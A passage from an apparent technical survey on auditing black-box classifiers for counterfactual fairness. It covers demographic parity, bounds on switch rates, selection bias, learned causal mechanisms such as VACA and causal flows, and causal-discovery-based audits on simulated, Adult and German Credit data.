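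Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this proof. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that the proof treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. A classifier's output is a number computed from Bob's file, and nothing guarantees that it would have stayed the same if he had been an immigrant. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they build a causal model of their own choice and that their claim fails for a model fixed in advance. But an auditor is interested in the process that actually produced Bob's file, and cannot choose it.

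Silva gives a counterexample. Let X(0) and X(1) be the values an entry on someone's file would take in each group, and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The predictor measures how far a person is from their own group's average, in standard deviations:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

The prediction Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But if someone's actual prediction is y, their counterfactual prediction has a mean of ρy and a variance of 1 − ρ². The two predictions are certain to match only if ρ is 1, and we cannot determine ρ from the data. A classifier that accepts everyone with Ŷ above zero accepts 50% of each group, and its switch rate is arccos(ρ)/π. This rate is zero when ρ is 1, about 14% when ρ is 0.9, and 100% when ρ is −1, as with the flip in the earlier example.

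An experiment by Rosenblatt and Witter on law school data supports the same conclusion. Two simple algorithms that enforce demographic parity had slightly lower prediction errors (0.919 and 0.921) than one of the original methods for counterfactual fairness (0.936). All three passed a statistical test for parity, but the original method ranked individuals very differently from the other two. Parity allows this because it restricts only the overall distribution of predictions, not who gets which one, though the researchers found the result surprising.

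Silva seems right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent. If the protected attribute A shares no causes with other variables, unequal acceptance rates rule out counterfactual fairness, but equal rates do not establish it. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that their version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people of the same underlying ability, but an auditor cannot check that kind of parity without a mechanism.

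### Which group test fits which graph

Demographic parity is not always the right group test either. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, compare it with two others. Equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates among people with the same actual outcome. Calibration requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group. They prove that each test is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under a different causal graph:

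- Demographic parity fits measurement error, as when race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it.
- Equalized odds fits selection on the label, where A and the outcome both affect who enters the data. For example, wealthier people and sick people may both be more likely to have lab tests.
- Calibration fits selection on the predictors, as when a bank has data only on customers who chose it partly because of their finances and their group.

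They illustrated this by adding a simulated sensitive attribute, and each type of bias in turn, to the Adult income data. They then built a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair and measured its gap between groups on each test, shown here in percentage points.

| Group test | Gap under measurement error | Gap under selection on the label | Gap under selection on the predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
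| Demographic parity | −0.05 | 13.21 | 14.28 |
| Equalized odds | 9.06 | −0.21 | 7.89 |
| Calibration | −81.58 | 22.25 | 0.40 |

In each column, only the matching test gives a gap close to zero. An auditor who used demographic parity on data with selection on the label would have reported a gap of 13 percentage points for a fair predictor.

The equivalences need strong assumptions. A must have no causes in common with the other variables, and the parts of the file that A affects must be independent of the outcome once A is known. The second assumption fails if nationality affects income and income affects fraud. Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. Silva's predictor violates this because it subtracts the group average to cancel the effect of A. A developer who trains a model to satisfy demographic parity may cancel effects in much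 the same way, so passing the test is least informative when the developer trained the model to pass it.

### What two acceptance rates imply

Even without a mechanism, the acceptance rates put limits on the switch rate. The derivation is elementary. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates in the two groups, and suppose that A shares no causes with any other variable. Then p₀ is also the share of the whole population that the classifier would accept if everyone were in group 0, and p₁ is the share if everyone were in group 1. The data do not show how far these are the same people. If q is the share accepted in both cases, then

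switch rate = (p₀ − q) + (p₁ − q) = p₀ + p₁ − 2q.

The overlap q cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. It also cannot be less than zero or less than p₀ + p₁ − 1, since two sets that add up to more than 100% of the population must overlap. Therefore

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ switch rate ≤ the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁.

With acceptance rates of 30% and 10%, the switch rate is between 20% and 40%. If both rates are 50%, it can be anything from 0% to 100%. The interval is much narrower for a fraud model that flags few people. If the model flags 2% of locals and 3% of immigrants, the switch rate is between 1% and 5%. At 5%, nobody would be flagged under both nationalities.

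Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work through equivalent algebra for two yes-or-no variables and prove that no set of statistical independences, such as demographic parity, is enough to limit the switch rate. They also show that if every entry on a file is discrete and A affects all of them, the only perfectly fair predictors in almost all causal models give everyone the same answer. This suggests that auditors should not expect a score of exactly zero.

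*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses the same kind of limits to study how many people are harmed by a change such as a new version of a website. In the example with acceptance rates of 30% and 10%, between 20% and 30% of people would lose acceptance by moving from the first group to the second, and at most 10% would gain acceptance.

Kallus shows that background information can narrow such intervals. An auditor can calculate the limits separately for people with the same value of a variable that A does not affect, then average them. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of both groups in one half of the population and 10% of both groups in the other half. Both groups have an overall acceptance rate of 50%, but the switch rate is at most 20% in each half, and therefore overall. Income would be unsuitable as the variable if nationality affects it.

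More queries to the black box do not narrow the interval by themselves, because the auditor still does not know which immigrant's file corresponds to which local's. Further assumptions about the mechanism can narrow it, and Rho and colleagues calculate limits of this kind from a causal graph.

The interval is most useful as a check on an estimated mechanism. If the acceptance rates are 30% and 10%, the interval is 20% to 40%. If the audit reports a switch rate outside it, such as 12%, then either the mechanism is wrong or A shares causes with other variables. The auditor has to allow for sampling error, though. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the acceptance rates is about 3.4 percentage points, so a switch rate of 18% would not prove either problem. The check applies only if the auditor switches A along every path. If some paths count as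 fair, the switch rate for the unfair ones can be below the lower limit.

A score inside the interval may still be wrong. For example, the audit that reported 0% for the flip would have passed this check, although the true value was 100%.

### Selection and shared causes

The interval assumes ignorability. In an audit for sex bias, this means that the files men would have had as women have the same distribution as the files of actual women. A similar assumption is safe in a randomised trial because chance decides who gets the treatment. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that ignorability is implausible for most fairness datasets. Sex at birth is close to random, but a dataset of law school applicants includes only people who went to college, took the admission test and applied. Some of the men in it might not have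 done all three if they had been women, especially in the 1950s.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all men and half of all women have high ability, and a classifier accepts exactly those people. Sex affects neither ability nor the decision, so the classifier is fair and its switch rate is zero. Everyone applies except three quarters of the low-ability women, who have been discouraged from applying. The classifier then accepts 50% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants. An auditor who assumed ignorability would conclude that the switch rate was between 30% and 70%.

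According to Fawkes and colleagues, an auditor who assumes ignorability should be able to justify one of three claims: the data cover the whole population, selection does not depend on the file and A in a way that links them, or its effects happen to cancel exactly. They also derive a test that can refute the assumption. Under ignorability, a woman's chance of being in the data, whatever her profile, cannot exceed

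P(in data | woman) / P(in data | man).

In the Adult dataset this ratio is about 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100, so a woman who met them had a probability of 1 of being included. This is above the limit, so ignorability fails for sex in one of the field's most popular datasets. Passing the test would not have shown that ignorability holds.

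This affects causal audits as well as group statistics, because most learned mechanisms also assume that the background terms are independent of A. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair according to a model with this assumption satisfies demographic parity on the data the model fits. They argue that if selection has broken ignorability, such a predictor achieves only parity. So although Rosenblatt and Witter were wrong about the definitions, their title may reasonably describe what some of the methods do in practice.

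Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem but disputes one of the examples. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time they can study. This person must be exceptional to have applied at all, but a model fitted to applicants would treat them as average among applicants without the disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can use the score the person would have had without the disability, and would then rank them at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. That is true if the counterfactual score is accurate, but a model fitted only to applicants would probably underestimate it, so the original concern stands.

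Shared causes violate ignorability even when nobody is missing from the data. Fawkes and colleagues left race out of their main analysis for this reason, since a child's race correlates with parental education, wealth and neighbourhood. The hypothetical teacher-firing system described earlier had the same problem, because neighbourhood affected both the level of a teacher's class and the chance of being fired. The system fired 5.8% of each group, and these equal rates would suggest a switch rate between 0% and 11.6%. Calculating the limits separately for rich and poor neighbourhoods and averaging them gives 9.6% to 17.4%, so the system cannot be counterfactually fair.

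That correction requires a record of the shared cause. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, consider what can be tested when a hidden factor affects both an applicant's choice of department and the admission decision. Comparing men and women within each department is then misleading. If sex has no direct effect on admission, however, every department d must satisfy

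maxₐ P(d, admitted | A = a) + maxₐ P(d, rejected | A = a) ≤ 1,

where P(d, admitted | A = a) is the share of all applicants of sex a who applied to department d and got in. A violation would be evidence of discrimination even with the hidden factor. But the left side cannot exceed 1 unless a department attracts more than half of all the applicants of one sex, which is unlikely at a university with 101 departments. The test would therefore almost never find discrimination at Berkeley, whether or not it occurred.

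### How fragile the group tests are

Group tests avoid counterfactuals, but they also make untested assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman et al., 2024) examines three common problems with the data. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one that matters, as when an employer uses performance reviews to measure employees' quality. Some people may be missing from the data. The organisation's other policies may also affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Of the benchmark datasets reviewed in the paper, 69% had the proxy problem, 85% had missing people, and 85% had outcomes affected by other policies. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

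They then measured how much these problems could matter on 14 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a naïve Bayes and a decision tree classifier to satisfy each of six group criteria, giving 18 classifiers per dataset. They assumed an auditor sees only the sensitive attribute, the outcome and the prediction. For a given amount of bias, a solver searched the causal models consistent with the data for the largest possible true gap between groups.

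Small amounts of bias in the data were often enough to make a test uninformative. If 5% of outcomes were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, a classifier trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds could have a true gap as large as mathematically possible. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller, but the classifier's good result on the recorded data could not rule it out. Tests that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most sensitive to bias.

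Demographic parity was the most robust, as expected, since it does not use the outcome and so is unaffected by errors in it. People missing from the data can still distort it, particularly for a small group. Suppose the data include 95 of every 100 people, and the classifier accepts 3 of the 10 immigrants among them. If the 5 missing people are all immigrants, the true acceptance rate for immigrants could be anywhere from 20% to 53%.

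Missing people affect the switch rate too. If it is 10% among the people in the data and 5% of the population is missing, the rate for the whole population is between 9.5% and 14.5%.

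## Experiments on simulated and public data

In a simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they know what each person's record would have been under a different value of the sensitive attribute. With public data, they have only the actual records. They can check whether a learned mechanism reproduces those records and whether the audit ranks classifiers in a plausible order, but an audit can pass both checks and still report the wrong score.

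### Three simulated black boxes

Helwegen and colleagues tested their audit on simulated people with a sensitive attribute A, a hidden factor Z and three covariates. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is standard normal. The first covariate averages −1.5 when A is 0 and −2.5 when A is 1. The third averages 1.5 and 2.5, and the second depends on Z but not on A. Z also affects how widely all three vary. The outcome is yes or no, with log-odds of

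−8.5 + 3A + ⅔(X₁² + X₂² + X₃²) + 2Z.

The researchers deleted Z from the data and fitted a CEVAE to the rest. They also trained three black boxes: a logistic regression, a second one with A's contribution held constant, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They then switched A for everyone in a test set and repeated the audit 20 times with new samples from the CEVAE.

| Black box | Score (higher is less fair) |
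|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 ± 0.002 |
| Logistic regression, A's contribution constant | 0.45 ± 0.002 |
| Random forest | 0.92 ± 0.028 |

They had predicted that the second regression would score lower than the first, and it did. They made no prediction for the forest and did not report a true score for any of the three models.

True scores would have been easy to obtain. In these equations, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers X₁ by 1 and raises X₃ by 1, whatever the value of Z, so a person's true counterfactual file differs from the original only in A and those two entries. Running the black boxes on the counterfactual files would have shown how far off each score was. The simulation code is public, so somebody could still do this.

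Judging by the equations, the test also seems to have been easy. A typical person with A = 0, covariates of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and Z = 0 has a 0.4% chance of a "yes". With A = 1, the chance would be 94%. It would still be 46% without the direct term, 3A, which explains why the second regression scored well above zero. (The closeness to 0.45 means little, since this calculation is for one person under the true process, not for a test set under a fitted regression.) When an effect is this large and shifts everyone's covariates by the same amount, an audit could rank the two regressions correctly even if the autoencoder had learned nothing about individuals. That may have happened here, since the regularisation term went to zero.

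The forest's score varied 14 times as much between repetitions as the regressions' scores did, possibly because a forest's output jumps wherever one of its trees splits the data, so small changes in a generated file can have a larger effect.

A second simulation in the same paper tested whether a CEVAE can separate causal paths. It combined the real covariates of 767 premature infants with invented treatments and outcomes. When the researchers withheld A from a predictor, its predictions for the two groups overlapped but kept two peaks, which came from the medical treatment. When they withheld the treatment as well, the peaks merged. The method could therefore remove the influence of A without removing that of the treatment. But overlapping predictions only establish something like demographic parity, so they do not show whether the counterfactuals for individual infants were right.

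### How accurate the learned counterfactuals are

Two other papers directly measured counterfactual errors in people's files, but not in audit scores. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues tested VACA, and Javaloy and colleagues tested causal normalizing flows. Both teams generated data from known equations, set one variable at a time to a new value, and compared the estimated values of the downstream variables with the true values. Both also tested CAREFL, an earlier normalizing flow that uses the causal order of the variables but no information about which arrows are missing.

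On a simulated loan dataset with seven variables, including gender, income and savings, VACA had a mean squared error of 0.103 and CAREFL had one of 0.112. A method that trains a separate autoencoder for each variable had an error of 0.41. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues suggest that this method's errors in one variable grow as they pass to the next.

The most useful results for an auditor come from comparing these errors with how well each model fitted the data.

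| Simulated data | Learner | Misfit to the data | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, 11 variables | CAREFL | 0.313 | 0.012 |
| Income data, 11 variables | VACA | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Linear chain, 5 variables | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Linear chain, 5 variables | Causal flow | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear data, 9 variables | CAREFL | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear data, 9 variables | Causal flow | 1.51 | 0.01 |

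The income results are from Sanchez-Martin and colleagues, and the others are from Javaloy and colleagues. The two teams used different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a dataset.

On the income data, VACA fitted about seven times better than CAREFL, but its counterfactual error was more than four times as large. On the linear chain, CAREFL had a marginally better fit but nearly six times the error. On the nine-variable data, the two flows fitted equally well, but their errors differed by a factor of eight. When Javaloy and colleagues gave their flow's background terms the wrong type of distribution, the fit worsened but the counterfactual error hardly changed.

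The shift and the flip showed that two models can fit equally well and disagree about individuals. These experiments show that this also happens with ordinary training on ordinary equations. An auditor with real data can measure the misfit but not the counterfactual error, and would have chosen the worse model for the income data. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues also chose each learner's settings by fit, as any auditor would have to.

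The causal flow's use of the causal graph seems to explain much of its difference from CAREFL. In a chain, each variable directly affects only the next one. CAREFL can still learn spurious shortcuts from the first variable to the last, but the graph rules these out for the causal flow. The graph gives no such advantage in a three-variable model where every possible arrow is present. CAREFL had the lower error on the linear version of that model (0.14 against 0.21), the only one of the 12 simulated models where it beat the causal flow.

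VACA did much worse in Javaloy and colleagues' tests than in those of its inventors. On the nine-variable data, its error was 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the causal flow. The two papers used different equations, even for a model that both call a nonlinear triangle, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, each method performed best or nearly best in the tests its inventors designed, and an independent comparison would be more convincing.

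The causal flow also trained much faster, by a factor of about 300 on the nine-variable data. This makes it more practical to refit the mechanism many times to estimate a score's uncertainty.

All 12 models in Javaloy and colleagues' comparison meet the assumptions of their method. None has hidden confounding, and no variable reverses its response to its background term when its parents change. An error of 0.01 therefore shows how accurate a causal flow is in favourable conditions.

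### What inaccurate counterfactuals do to predictions

Zhou and colleagues studied how errors in counterfactual files affect predictors that rely on them. In their simulations, X is the sum of U and a multiple of A, and the outcome depends on X, U and random noise. They compared three predictors designed to be counterfactually fair:

- The first uses only the background term U.
- The second uses U and the average of the actual and counterfactual X.
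- The third is their own method, which averages a predictor's outputs for the actual and counterfactual files.

With the true counterfactuals, all three methods were perfectly fair, and averaging the outputs was the most accurate of the three. An ordinary predictor was more accurate than all of them, but unfair.

The researchers then added random errors to the counterfactuals and to U, and measured unfairness against the true counterfactuals. When the errors averaged zero, larger errors tended to make the predictors less fair, and averaging the outputs remained the best method at every noise level. But when the errors had a constant part of only 0.001 and little random variation, the other two predictors were fairer than averaging.

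This reversal probably happens because a constant error cancels out in those two predictors. Suppose every estimate of U is too high by the same amount. A predictor that uses only U is then wrong by the same amount whether Bob is a local or an immigrant, so his two predictions still agree. When the outputs are averaged, the error affects only the estimated file, which is the immigrant version if Bob is a local and the local version if he is an immigrant. If the predictor is nonlinear, the same error can affect the two versions differently. So the average size of the errors is not enough to predict how much unfairness they will cause.

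Some of the damage came from the predictor, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on real files that the inaccurate counterfactual files did not resemble. When they replaced it with the exact formula for the best prediction, the same errors harmed their method less. An auditor can't make this replacement, because the audit has to test the classifier the developer built.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the records of law students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. They treated the autoencoder as the true process and used it to generate artificial students and their true counterfactuals, which they hid from the predictors and used only to measure fairness. A version of their method that also trains on estimated counterfactual records was both fairer and more accurate than the two rivals. A test with the Adult income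 data gave similar results. But in that test, the same type of autoencoder generated both the true and the estimated counterfactuals, with one difference in their inputs. A real population is unlikely to resemble the auditor's model so closely.

This design would suit an audit well. Researchers could hide the true counterfactuals, have an auditor estimate a mechanism and use it to score a black-box classifier's fairness, and then compare that score with the true one. None of the simulations in these four papers makes that comparison.

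### German Credit

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants, 690 men and 310 women, and classifies 700 of them as good credit risks. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues used it to audit classifiers for sex bias. They took their graph from earlier work by Chiappa, which puts the variables into four groups: sex, age, credit history (loan amount and repayment record) and finances (checking account, savings and housing). They trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine, which separates good risks from bad ones with a boundary, on four sets of inputs:

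- "Full" uses every variable.
- "Unaware" uses every variable except sex.
- "Fair-x" uses only variables that sex does not affect according to the graph, which seems to leave only age.
- "Fair-z" uses the hidden terms that VACA infers from a file, except the one for sex.

The table gives the unfairness measured by VACA, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over ten training runs of VACA.

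| Inputs | Unfairness, logistic regression | Unfairness, support vector machine | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.30 ± 3.22 | 14.01 ± 2.26 | 61% | 66% |
| Unaware | 17.65 ± 3.20 | 13.27 ± 2.28 | 62% | 64% |
| Fair-x | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 43% | 51% |
| Fair-z | 0.44 ± 0.24 | 0.51 ± 0.19 | 64% | 64% |

Deleting sex from the inputs lowered the measured unfairness by less than one percentage point. This fits the earlier argument that deletion is a weak remedy, though the difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. However, Sanchez-Martin and colleagues report that the full classifier was consistently less fair than the unaware one, which did not use sex as an input.

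Retraining VACA with the same graph typically moved the score by 16% to 18% of its value. Helwegen and colleagues reported much narrower margins, which did not include this source of error.

If sex does not affect age, a classifier that uses only age, such as fair-x, should score exactly zero. The fair-x classifiers score 0.14 to 0.16 points, presumably because VACA does not reproduce people's ages perfectly. They therefore serve as an unintended control, and the noise they reveal is tiny compared with the scores of 13 to 18 points. But they don't measure noise in the other entries, such as savings or loan amount, which VACA may reproduce less well.

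Javaloy and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a causal flow and the same grouping of variables. The full classifiers were again the least fair, followed by the unaware ones and then the fair ones, but the unfairness values were very different. For the unaware support vector machine, the flow gave 2.78 ± 0.40, about a fifth of VACA's 13.27.

The two scores may differ for several reasons. The teams trained their own classifiers on different splits of the data. The formula in Javaloy and colleagues' paper lets changes in opposite directions cancel out, whereas VACA's measure uses absolute values. Noise from the autoencoder may also have inflated VACA's score. Without a true score, we can't tell which is more accurate. A regulator who saw only one score would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

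Javaloy and colleagues also used their flow to generate files in which every applicant is a man, and found that these closely matched the files of real men. The shift and the flip would also pass this check. Individual counterfactuals are a particular concern here because all seven variables are discrete, so the inferred background terms depend partly on added noise.

### Classifiers that were bound to pass

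The ranking of the classifiers is the main evidence that these audits work. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on it because the true process is unknown. Javaloy and colleagues go further and describe their unfairness metrics as accurate. But the fair classifiers rank where they do almost entirely because of how the researchers built them.

Javaloy and colleagues' counterpart to fair-z is a classifier that uses all the background terms inferred by the flow except the one for sex. It scored 0.00 for both types of model. To audit it, they switched sex in the flow and kept the other background terms the same. The classifier then uses the flow to recover those same terms from the resulting file, so its output cannot change, even if the flow has learned the wrong mechanism.

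Bob's combined predictor got a misleading zero in much the same way, because the developer and the auditor shared a mistaken estimate of how nationality affects income.

The fair-x classifiers pass for another reason, which is that the graph has no arrow from sex to age. Every mechanism that respects the graph therefore leaves age unchanged when sex changes, and a classifier based on age gets a score near zero. Such a classifier could still favour one sex if the women in the data tend to be younger than the men, perhaps because lenders attract or accept them at different ages. The auditor can at least check whether age and sex are independent in the data, as Helwegen and colleagues did with age and ethnicity.

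The remaining comparison, between the full and unaware classifiers, is somewhat better evidence because deleting a sensitive attribute does not necessarily make a classifier fairer. For the car insurer described earlier, it made the classifier less fair. But most people would have guessed the expected order without an audit.

A stronger test would swap the mechanisms, auditing the flow's fair classifier with VACA and VACA's with the flow. Both classifiers would pass if both mechanisms were accurate, so if either classifier failed, at least one mechanism would be wrong, though the test wouldn't show which. Passing would still be weak evidence if both mechanisms used the same incorrect graph.

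### Loan terms set by the lender

The German Credit audits treat the loan amount as a characteristic of the applicant. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object to this because lenders help decide the amount, duration and interest rate of a loan, and may discriminate when they do. They applied causal flows to four widely used loan datasets, using a graph in which the sensitive attribute can affect these terms both directly and through characteristics such as salary and savings. The terms can in turn affect whether the applicant repays.

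The paper's total treatment disparity compares the terms people received with the terms they would have received if their sensitive attribute had been different. The direct treatment disparity does the same but keeps salary, savings and similar characteristics at their actual values. Suppose a woman pays 9% interest. If the flow estimates that she would have earned more as a man and paid 7%, the total disparity is 2 percentage points. If a man with her actual salary and savings would have paid 8%, the direct disparity is 1 percentage point.

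Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the datasets show potential disparities in loan terms and that these disparities had discriminatory effects on repayment. They studied lenders' past decisions rather than the outputs of a black box, but their objection also applies to audits. If a bank charges women higher interest rates and its risk model uses the rate as an input, part of the effect of sex passes through the rate. An auditor who leaves the rate unchanged in the counterfactual file will miss that part.

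The estimated effects on repayment need more caution than the disparities in terms. Majumdar and colleagues measure these effects as the share of people whose repayment would change if they had received the counterfactual terms. Repayment is a yes-or-no variable, and the earlier example of partners in debt showed that data on such variables generally cannot determine how many individuals would change. Their framework also starts from people whose loans were approved. If lenders require stricter qualifications from women, the women in the data will be more creditworthy than the men in ways the files may not record, and a flow that assumes no hidden confounding will misestimate the terms those women would have received as men.

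## Studies that vary the graph and the hidden confounding

The experiments above kept the causal graph fixed, and most of them assumed no hidden confounding. An auditor can change one of these assumptions, repeat the audit and see how much the score changes. A score that hardly changes is more trustworthy, but only if the assumptions tested included those most likely to affect it. The worked examples and recalculations below are new unless credited to a paper.

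### Auditing with many graphs

Valério and colleagues audit a classifier with every graph that a search algorithm finds plausible, instead of a single graph drawn by an expert. The auditor only has to supply restrictions, such as "nothing on the file can cause nationality". The procedure then has five steps:

1. Resample the training records with replacement.
2. Run causal discovery, which infers arrows from the statistical dependences in the data. The algorithm used here, Best Order Score Search, tries different orderings of the variables and looks for the graph with the best score, which rises with fit and falls with each extra arrow.
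3. List all the graphs that fit the resampled data equally well and obey the restrictions.
4. Fit linear equations to each of these graphs, generate a counterfactual file for everyone in a test set, and calculate the switch rates.
5. Repeat all this, usually 100 times, and report the average switch rate and the range that covers the middle 95% of the graphs.

The third step is necessary because we often cannot tell from data which way an arrow points. Suppose nationality and debt are correlated, but the correlation disappears among people with the same income. Three graphs fit this pattern equally well: nationality → income → debt, debt → income → nationality, and nationality ← income → debt. Switching nationality changes something else on the file only in the first graph.

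Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree. For an arrow that appears in a share p of them, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 if all the graphs agree about the arrow and 1 if half of them contain it. They average this over all the arrows that appear at least once, and separately over the arrows among A and the variables it affects, which matter most for the audit.

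### One simulation, five restrictions

The experiment tested the method on 1,000 simulated people with a yes-or-no attribute A, two continuous variables, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome that depends on X₁ and X₂. The classifiers did not use A. The table shows the positive switch rate of a logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1.

| Restriction | Average switch rate | Middle 95% of graphs | Entropy around A |
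|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 | 0.61 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.37 |
| Full order: A, X₁, X₂ | 0.576 | 0.500 to 0.626 | 0.15 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 | 0.90 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 | 0.26 |

The published entropies are consistent with the search having linked A to X₁ and X₁ to X₂ in 91 of the 100 resamples, and all three pairs in the other nine. A is a coin flip in the simulation, so the true graph is almost certainly A → X₁ → X₂.

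This account also explains the average of 0.205. Without restrictions, the 100 resamples produce 327 graphs, and 118 of them (36%) contain the arrow A → X₁. Those graphs give a switch rate of about 0.58 and nearly all the others give zero, so hardly any graph has a rate near the average. The average also depends on how many graphs fit each resample equally well. The nine resamples with three links produce six graphs each and the others produce three, so each of the nine gets twice the weight of any other resample for no good reason.

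Similarly, the range from 0 to 0.600 is not a confidence interval in the usual sense, as it does not have a 95% chance of containing the true switch rate. An auditor would learn more from a list of the distinct results and the graph behind each one. The switch rate is about 58% if A affects X₁ and about zero if it doesn't.

The true graph has no arrow from A to X₂, but forbidding that arrow barely changes the result because it leaves open whether A affects X₁ or X₁ affects A. Requiring A to come first rules out an effect of X₁ on A, and the switch rate rises to 0.579.

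The choice of classifier matters too. With A first, a random forest's scores for a person's counterfactual files had an average variance of 0.018, about 30 times that of the logistic regression. Small differences between the fitted equations evidently affect a forest more, as they did in the simulation by Helwegen and colleagues.

### How a wrong restriction leads to a confident acquittal

Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ rules out the main effect of A, and the measured switch rate falls from 0.579 to 0.004. Valério and colleagues use this to illustrate how assumptions can support or refute a finding of discrimination. It is also a warning, because the audit does not reveal that the restriction is false.

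A and X₁ are still correlated, so the search has to link them, and since it cannot draw A → X₁, it draws X₁ → A. By my reconstruction of the graphs, this happens in all 209, and in 200 of them A affects no other variable.

 The reversed graphs fit the data exactly as well as the true one, so a check of the fit would not expose the mistake.

An auditor can't detect the error from the entropy either. The entropy around A is 0.26 with the false restriction and 0.37 with the true restriction that A comes first, so the wrong audit looks more certain. Valério and colleagues suggest that the data support a restriction if adding it lowers uncertainty. Their own simulation contradicts this, since the false restriction lowered the entropy from 0.61 to 0.26.

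In a real audit, the auditor could notice the problem from the direction of the arrows. If the auditor forbids an effect of nationality on income, the search will return an arrow from income to nationality, which is absurd if nationality means country of birth. The auditor should therefore also forbid all arrows into A. In the simulation, the graph could then no longer account for the correlation between A and X₁ among people with the same X₂, and it would fit the data worse. Valério and colleagues leave for future work any tests of how well the restrictions fit the data.

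### Sex and income in the Adult data

Valério and colleagues also audited three classifiers for sex bias on the Adult census data. The classifiers use age, education, working hours, occupation and similar variables, but not sex, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers ran the search once without restrictions and once with the rule that age, native country, race and sex come before all other variables and do not affect one another.

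Without restrictions, the audit pointed towards no discrimination but was inconclusive, because the share of men who would lose a high-income prediction if they were women varied widely between graphs. With the rule, this share rose and varied less, and Valério and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the classifiers are unfair to women. They also applied the method to Florida court records, where a similar rule led to a confident finding of racial bias.

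The Adult result is plausible, and the restriction on sex is hard to dispute, since a person's occupation does not determine their sex. But the narrow range comes from only ten resamples, which produced 16 graphs under the rule. The entropy around A rose from 0.65 to 0.76 even as the switch rates became more consistent. The graphs differed more in their arrows, but the differences had less effect on the classifiers' decisions. An auditor should look at the spread of the switch rates first and treat the entropy as background.

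### What the ranges leave out

The ranges cover uncertainty about the arrows and some of the sampling error in the coefficients, because each resample gets its own fitted equations. They omit errors that all the graphs share.

Hidden variables are the most serious of these. If unmeasured parental wealth affects both income and debt, the search will add an arrow between income and debt to account for their correlation. With enough data, nearly every resample will produce an arrow between them, and the entropy may be low because the graphs all contain the same error.

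The search algorithm also assumes that the data have no selection bias, but Fawkes and colleagues showed that the Adult dataset's inclusion rules violate ignorability for sex. The search is restricted to graphs in which neither sex nor age affects the other, so if those rules create a correlation between the two, it must account for the correlation in some other way.

All the equations are also linear. For Bob, a linear equation gave a counterfactual income of 0.7 and a normalizing flow with the same graph gave 0.6. If immigrants' incomes really are less spread out, refitting the linear equation to a hundred resamples of the data would never produce the flow's answer. The same problem arises with the shift and the flip from the earlier example, because every linear model with additive errors assumes the shift.

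### Comparing causal models without averaging them

According to Valério and colleagues, *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main discovery algorithms, tests them on simulated and real data, and examines how sensitive causal fairness measures are to the resulting graph. It analyses a single graph or a single class of equivalent graphs at a time, and does not measure the uncertainty within it. Comparing algorithms complements resampling, because 100 runs of one algorithm cannot show what a different algorithm would have found.

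*When Worlds Collide* (Russell et al., 2017) trains a predictor to be approximately counterfactually fair under a few causal models at once, all handwritten by experts. An auditor can similarly score a black box under each model and report the worst result alongside the others. In the simulation above, the worst result would be about 58%, compared with an average of 21% over the graphs.

The worst case is a sensible standard for someone who wants to guarantee that a classifier is fair. It is less suitable for accusing a developer of discrimination, because a single far-fetched causal model could produce a high score. To support an accusation, the auditor would want to show that even the lowest score among the plausible causal models is unacceptable. In the simulation without restrictions, that score is zero, so the accusation would fail until someone established that A comes before X₁.

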